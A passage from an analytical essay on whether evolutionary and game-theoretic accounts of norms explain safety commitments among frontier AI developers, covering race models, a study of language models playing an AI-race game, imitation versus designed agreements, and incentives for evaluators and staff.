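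People's behaviour changed much less with risk than the evolutionary model predicts. Under strong selection, the model predicts unsafe rates of about 99, 98 and 2 percent for the three groups. Fernández Domingos and Han got close to the observed rates by setting *β* to 0.01 and letting developers change strategy at random 5 percent of the time. At that *β*, a developer copies another that earns 10 more only 52 percent of the time, barely more often than it would copy one that earns the same. The model therefore fits the data only when a strategy's payoff has very little influence on whether it spreads.

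The experiment also did not test imitation, because each participant played a single race and could not copy more successful players. A setback hurt only the winner, so the results do not show how people would behave if one player's recklessness could ruin both.

### Language models in the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven AI language models play the same game. They collected 60 sequences of choices from each model and compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people.

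| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

Averages hide much of the difference between people and the models. A clustering program sorted most of the sequences into eleven patterns, and people produced all eleven. Every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into two of them, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three mostly safe ones. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so its behavior changed with risk much more sharply than people's did.

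The rival's last move was the best predictor of choices for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on who was ahead, and those of two Gemini models depended more on the level of risk. Telling a model to act as a very risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's own attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

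Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither showed the steady rise that a widening dilemma zone might produce, but the payoffs and prompts also changed with group size.

It is unclear how well the seven models in the comparison understood the game, because Pham and colleagues tested understanding in a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for people in testing whether a norm would hold, and neither group resembles a company's board.

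### Imitation and strategy

The evolutionary models need a large population, many chances for developers to copy one another, and payoffs that developers can compare. Only about half a dozen developers are at the frontier. In a group that small, one company's unusual decision changes the race for everyone, whereas its effect would soon fade in a population of 100.

Copying the winner also requires more than one race. If the first company to automate AI research gains a permanent lead, there will be no second race. Companies could learn from smaller contests, such as races to release a coding tool, but a company that fails in one of these loses only a product, so companies would learn little about a disaster that would end the competition.

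Developers in the model compare average payoffs, which account for possible disasters, whereas real companies see only what happened. Two unsafe developers that escape disaster earn 77 each, however large the risk was, while two safe developers earn 51 each. Companies that copied only the survivors would therefore skip precautions at every level of risk.

A more basic objection is that the framework replaces strategic choice with natural selection. Developers forecast what rivals will do, negotiate, and can change course before anyone has won or lost. The models of forward-looking developers discussed earlier include some of this behavior. Imitation is a reasonable approximation when companies know too little to calculate and follow whoever seems to be succeeding. The experiment gives some support to this view, since people apparently responded more to their rivals than to the risk. But matching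 a rival's last move differs from copying a strategy because it succeeded.

The two approaches agree at some levels of risk and differ at others. With the payoffs above and no later dealings between the developers, racing is the better choice for each when the risk is between 33 and about 67 percent, so a calculating developer and an imitator would both develop unsafely. Between 67 and 78 percent, the race is an assurance game, but unsafe development still spreads by imitation. At a 70 percent risk, a calculating developer will develop safely if it is at least about 81 percent sure that its rival will too. A credible agreement could give two developers that confidence before the race begins, whereas a population of imitators would become safe only after enough of its members had switched to safe development by chance.

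## Whether selection can explain norms made by design

Skyrms, Binmore and Han all describe selected norms. A selected norm is common because those who followed it had more offspring, survived longer or attracted more imitators. AI developers' norms, as far as they have any, are designed norms, which people drafted and adopted to reach a result they foresaw. A sceptic can argue from this difference that evolutionary theories of fairness don't apply to the developers:

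1. An evolutionary theory explains a norm by variation, inheritance and differential success over many rounds.
2. Frontier developers are few, have no offspring and may face a single decisive race.
3. People draft the developers' norms and foresee what the norms will do.
4. Evolutionary theories therefore do not explain the developers' norms.

### Copying instead of offspring

The lack of offspring is the easiest difficulty to answer. In *Beyond Homo Economicus*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2000) says a full evolutionary explanation requires that something generate different traits, that something replicate them, and that some traits replicate more than others because of their consequences. None of this has to be biological. Companies, for example, try different safety rules and copy each other's.

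Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich have worked out in detail how copying can replace reproduction. Richerson and Henrich argue in *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions* (2012) that when costs and benefits are hard to judge, people who copy the most successful person or the majority can do better than people who rely only on their own calculations. In their models, copying can lead a group to any of several stable outcomes, depending on the group's history. As the punishment experiments suggested, the pressures that sustain a cooperative norm can also sustain a harmful one, so the spread of a norm by copying is not evidence that the norm is good.

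Copying can even destroy a norm that every developer would gain by keeping. Suppose six developers each play the earlier assurance game against the other five in turn. Each player gets 3 if both are careful and 0.5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2.5 and its careful rival gets 0. The table shows average payoffs.

| Careful developers | Payoff to a careful developer | Payoff to a racing developer | What a racing developer would get by switching to care |
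|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Racers earn more than careful developers in every row, so companies that copied the most successful would all end up racing, even if five of the six began carefully. Companies that calculated their own best choice would all end up careful once four of them were careful. The difference is clearest in the last row, where the one racer has cut its own payoff from 3 to 2.5 but everyone else's from 3 to 2.4, so it looks like the company to imitate. *Human ultrasociality and the invisible hand* (Wilson and Gowdy, 2014) makes the general point that behaviour good for a group seldom gives an individual an advantage over the rest of the group.

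Imitation can therefore replace reproduction among developers, but in this example it would lead them to race. If six such developers settled on restraint, that would need an explanation other than copying success.

### Profits as a filter

Competition might also select among companies' rules without anyone copying anything. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian proposed treating the economy as a mechanism that keeps firms that make profits and discards those that make losses. As quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023), he wrote that it does not matter "through what process of reasoning or motivation" a firm succeeded. In his illustration, drivers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer further out will find drivers only on that road and may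 think they planned their route.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter set out a fuller theory in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), in which a firm's routines (its settled ways of doing things such as pricing or testing) play the role that genes play in biology. Profitable firms grow and carry their routines with them, while firms with poor results search for new ones. Since managers search on purpose, the theory allows for foresight. This is a good answer to the sceptic's point about drafting, because designed rules also survive or disappear with the firms that use them. A testing rule that a company's lawyers wrote last month can still help the company grow or help to ruin it.

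But the filter works badly on a shared hazard. Henrich (2003), in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation*, analyses the spread of cooperation with an equation by the geneticist George Price:

*w̄* Δ*x̄* = Cov(*wᵢ*, *xᵢ*) + E(*wᵢ* Δ*xᵢ*)

For developers, let *xᵢ* be 1 if company *i* follows a norm and 0 if it doesn't, and let *wᵢ* be the factor by which the company grows. The left side is the change in how common the norm is, multiplied by average growth. The covariance on the right is positive if companies that follow the norm grow faster than the others. The last term is the average change in companies' own conduct, weighted by their growth.

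Only careful developers bear the burden of taking care, which makes the covariance between care and success negative. A disaster that ruins every developer can't make it positive, because it harms careful and careless developers alike. Competition therefore selects against restraint unless carelessness also harms the careless developer in particular, for example through a fine, lost customers or an accident that affects only that company.

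Henrich's answer to this kind of problem is competition between groups. Different groups settle into different stable norms, and groups with more cooperative norms tend to prosper and spread at the expense of the rest. This process acted on many tribes and towns over human history, but AI development has perhaps two national industries, American and Chinese, and a disaster caused by the more reckless one would also harm other countries.

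Henrich drops the last term of the equation when he applies it to genes, to isolate natural selection from other forces such as mutation. For designed norms, that term may be the most important one. If one of six developers follows a norm, and an accord leads two of the others to adopt it before any of the six has grown or shrunk, the norm's share rises from a sixth to a half and the covariance term contributes nothing.

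### Foresight and the invisible hand

Even without selection, people can produce a pattern that nobody planned. Adam Smith wrote of an invisible hand that leads a person to promote an end he did not intend. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) describes two kinds of invisible-hand explanation that the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished. An aggregate explanation shows how many separate actions add up to a pattern. A functional-evolutionary explanation shows how a pattern survives because it serves its society. For example, Hopi rain ceremonies may have survived because they brought a scattered people together.

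Ullmann-Margalit's main example of the aggregate kind is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. It starts with 35 white and 35 black residents in random order along one street. Residents move if people of their own colour are a minority among the nearest houses, and they go to the nearest place where they are not. After two rounds everyone is content and the street consists of six segregated clusters, which nobody had wanted.

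Ullmann-Margalit thought that aggregate explanations account for how a pattern emerged and functional-evolutionary ones for why it continues. In a later paper, *The Invisible Hand and the Cunning of Reason* (1997), she traced the conservative use of the invisible hand to argue against social planning to a failure to distinguish the two kinds of explanation. Explaining how an institution could have arisen without a planner is not evidence that it serves anyone well.

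Friedrich Hayek, the best-known defender of unplanned order, held that many useful rules spread because groups that followed them prospered, often without understanding why, and that no planner could gather the knowledge such rules contain. His theory doesn't require people to be irrational. Norman Barry, in *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, stresses that such theories explain the whole by the actions of individuals. The weak point is inferring that a rule is good because it survived. *Two rhetorical strategies of laissez-faire* argues that anyone who, like Hayek, sees society as more than the sum of its parts needs a "black box", such as an evolutionary process, to conclude that governments should leave it alone.

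Hayek's argument applies less to AI developers than it seems to. Few inherited rules cover how to build machines that might escape their makers' control, so developers who draft new ones aren't discarding much accumulated wisdom. Hayek also accepted that an unplanned order can rest on deliberately made rules. For example, developers might draft a rule on reporting incidents, and insurers, recruits and customers might then build practices around the reports that the drafters hadn't planned.

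Definitions of an invisible-hand process differ in how much foresight they allow. *Off the Hinges of Custom* (1988) excludes anything that results from deliberate design or explicit agreement, so it rules out the White House Accord. Ullmann-Margalit required that the people involved neither foresee nor intend the result. Curren considers this too strict and requires only that no person or group has all three of the foresight, effort and power needed to bring the result about. A developer has all three over its own policy, but it lacks the power to make that policy the industry's custom. A designed rule can therefore become an industry norm partly through an invisible hand.

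### Four meanings of "explain"

The sceptic overlooks that explaining a norm can mean explaining where it came from, why it persists, why it has the content it has, or why people feel bound by it. Selection, incentives and design contribute differently to each of these explanations.

| Question | Selection | Incentives | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the norm come from? | Little, if it has a known author and date | Why someone wanted such a rule | Who drafted it, when and for what purpose |
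| Why does it persist? | Only if companies that keep it do better or attract more imitators | What each company would lose by breaking it | Which monitors and penalties the drafters provided |
| Why does it have this content? | Why some rules seem fair and are easy to accept | Who had the power to insist | What the drafters were trying to achieve |
| Why do people feel bound by it? | Why humans can come to value a rule for its own sake | Why they comply, which is a different matter | Who agreed to it, and by what procedure |

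Confusing the first two questions is an old mistake in social science. Jon Elster argued in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) that an institution's benefits explain it only if the people who produce them do not intend them, the group that enjoys them does not recognise their source, and the benefits sustain the institution through some identifiable feedback. He thought social scientists hardly ever showed such a feedback, whereas biologists could point to natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) accepts that a norm's useful function may help it persist but says this function is usually not why the norm emerged. By contrast, people usually propose a designed norm for its expected benefit, but that benefit may do nothing to sustain it.

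Selection can explain the broad features of these norms' content but not details such as why Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days. Drafters still have to write rules that people will accept. In *Institutions and Human Nature*, Boyer (2021) presents an argument developed with Michael Bang Petersen that institutions which fit evolved intuitions develop more easily, take less effort to obey and last longer. By this reasoning, "nobody trains while the others wait" should be easier to sustain than a threshold stated in log-perplexity, even if the threshold is a better measure of danger. It also implies that people might support an intuitive rule for the wrong reasons.

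Anderson thinks evolutionary game theory has neglected why people feel bound by norms. Skyrms's model may show that equal division becomes common, but she asks how it explains why people consider an unequal division unfair and not just unexpected. Drawing on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, she answers that when people who think of themselves as "we" jointly accept a rule, each gains a reason to follow it and becomes answerable to the rest. Signing a pledge together can create such a commitment in a day, which no selection process could do.

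Selection is still part of the explanation, because people must first be capable of such commitments. Richerson and Henrich suggest several reasons why evolution might have given them this capacity. Someone who simply follows the rule avoids the effort and mistakes of working out each time whether breaking it would be worthwhile, and is somewhat protected from the temptation of immediate rewards. They add that researchers have done little to model this question.

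The sceptic is therefore right about where the developers' norms came from and mostly right about their detailed content. Anderson similarly argues that natural selection is too slow to explain most recorded cultural change. But evolution is still relevant, because the people who draft, enforce and obey the norms have evolved dispositions, and competition may yet determine which norms last. Anderson also endorses Amartya Sen's view that selection and deliberate design can both help to establish the same norm.

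### What drafters can do that selection can't

Drafters can get all developers to switch at once. In the six-developer example, if all six are racing, at least four must switch to care together before staying careful pays off. If each tried care by chance in 5 percent of rounds, four or more would do so together about once in 11,600 rounds, or nearly 3,000 years with a round every three months. All six could agree to switch at a meeting in an afternoon, and each would then have a reason to keep the agreement as long as it trusted enough of the others to do the same.

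They can also change the payoffs. The earlier penalty of just over 0.5 for racing would be enough to deter companies that calculate their best strategy, but companies that copy successful rivals would need a larger one. A single careful developer would attract imitators only if the penalty exceeded 0.9, the gap between its payoff and the racers'. A penalty large enough for companies that calculate may therefore be too small if boards judge a strategy by which rival is doing best.

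The same freedom lets drafters favour themselves. The earlier leader and follower would get 6 and 2 without an agreement and 12 together with one. A leader that wrote the agreement alone could keep 9.9 and leave 2.1, and a follower that looked only at its own gain would sign. Evolved feelings may offer some protection, since people in bargaining experiments often reject a small share even though they then get nothing. Anderson reports that Fehr and Gächter explain similar behaviour by the intentions people see in an offer. A follower may accept a poor share set by an impartial formula but refuse the same share from a rival that wrote the rule.

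Untested rules are also easier to exploit. Villagers have had generations to look for loopholes in the rules about their forest, but nobody has yet tested a new limit on AI capability in this way. OpenAI's perplexity measure is already known to miss what developers add in later stages of training. Drafters can reduce this weakness by building in some trial and error. Several developers could try different waiting periods and publish the results, or an agreement could expire after a year unless its members renewed it. This works only when people can see that a rule has failed and can survive the failure.

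Designed norms are at least easier to change on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares social norms to a grammar, which nobody designed. It also cites the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's argument that social norms are difficult to regulate with because, unlike laws, there is no simple way to change them deliberately. A standards body can amend its text, but the expectations that staff and rivals have formed around a rule won't change immediately.

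### Who enforces the enforcer

A designed norm, however well drafted, must meet the same conditions as one that arose by selection. Either each developer must do better by keeping it as long as the others do, or someone must punish breaches and have a reason to do so. A law moves this problem from the companies to a regulator, whose officials must be willing to act against powerful firms. The Nasdaq dealers' association, for example, had rules and penalties but for years did not use them.

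Suppose an evaluator has contracts with five developers, each worth 1, and discovers a breach at one of them. If the evaluator reports the breach, that developer will cancel its contract, leaving the evaluator with 4. If the evaluator keeps quiet, it keeps all 5 unless its silence is exposed, in which case it loses everything. Reporting is the better choice if the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. An evaluator with only one client would lose its whole income by reporting and could never gain by it. A ban on working for two developers at once, which OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed, could therefore weaken evaluators' incentive to be honest.

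Anderson doubts that incentives alone can explain norms, because in a chain of punishers, like Axelrod's metanorms, each punisher needs another to enforce the duty to punish, and the chain never ends. Game theorists can reply that the punishers may form a circle, in which each member's threat supports the others', and the folk theorem shows that such arrangements can be stable. Anderson could still ask how the circle started and what happens if people stop believing in it. She cites Timur Kuran's account of Eastern Europe, where Communist rule outlasted most people's belief in it because each person thought the others still supported it, and then collapsed when everyone learned otherwise. Developers might likewise keep a norm that no company privately values until one of them admits that it doesn't value it.

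### A pledge and its copy

The evaluator pledge resembles cultural evolution in that Anthropic introduced a variant and OpenAI copied it. But Anderson's scheme also requires that a trait spread because of its consequences. When Altman promised to do the same, no embedded evaluator had yet reported from inside either company, so OpenAI could not have been copying a practice that had proved successful.

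OpenAI might have copied Anthropic because Anthropic was prestigious. Richerson and Henrich describe how people let a successful person influence them even on matters unrelated to the success. Or OpenAI might have judged that refusing would look bad to staff and officials. A company with that concern would copy what outsiders could see and do less of the rest. OpenAI let in well-known evaluators but gave none of them the task of checking whether it keeps its own commitments, which fits the second explanation somewhat better than the first. This evidence is weak because the evaluators also had a say in the terms.

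The differences between the two versions aren't random mutations either, because people negotiated them. So design explains most of how the pledge began and changed. Selection could still explain its future, for example if companies that dropped their evaluators lost staff and shrank, and others noticed. With so few companies, this would be hard to establish. Suppose three of six developers kept their evaluators and those three then grew the fastest. Even if evaluators made no difference, this would happen one time in twenty.

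Meanwhile, incentives sustain the pledge, but they are untested because neither company has yet faced a report damaging enough to make it want to get rid of its evaluators.

### Fair-minded staff in a company with other goals

Any evolved sense of fairness in a company belongs to the people it employs. In *The Evolution of Morality and the End of Economic Man*, the economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2013) argues that understanding an organisation requires understanding the moral motives of the people in it. He holds that moral feelings have an inherited basis, while moral judgement also requires language and deliberation. Employees can therefore apply inherited feelings about fairness to new activities, such as training an AI model.

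Such feelings affect how people work. Anderson describes experiments by Fehr and Gächter in which participants played firms and workers. The firms often offered more pay than was needed to get the effort they could enforce, and the workers responded with more effort than they had to give. The workers still gave less than the firms asked for, so self-interest mattered too. If staff think a developer is breaking its word, it might lose this extra effort before anyone resigns. That would harm research, where managers can't easily tell who is trying.

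Whether staff can restrain the company depends on how their individual reactions add up. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness to act can greatly change what a group does. Suppose ten key researchers object to a breach. One will resign alone, another will resign once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, so all ten leave. If the second researcher instead waits for two resignations, only the first leaves, although the group's feelings have hardly changed. A thousand signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show that many employees want coordinated restraint, but not how many would quit or how many resignations each would wait for.

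Evolved dispositions can also work in the company's favour. Hodgson quotes Darwin's view that obedience helped tribes hold together. People are usually loyal to a particular group, and a researcher's group may be the company rather than the whole industry or the public. A researcher who thinks of colleagues as "we" may see the race as a contest that "we" deserve to win. Gilbert's account, as Anderson presents it, also implies that people who accept a role often take on the goals that come with it. Directors have the same inherited feelings as researchers, but their role is to serve the company's interests.

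If breaking a norm is worth more to a company's owners than the staff they would lose, they have a financial reason to break it and recruit people who mind less. Over time, the workforce may change to suit the company's incentives. If careful researchers are scarce and prefer careful employers, the owners have a reason to keep the norm, as Amodei says is the case at Anthropic. Staff feelings therefore give a designed norm some support that its drafters did not have to create. The amount depends on the researchers' bargaining power, which would shrink if AI took over more of their work.
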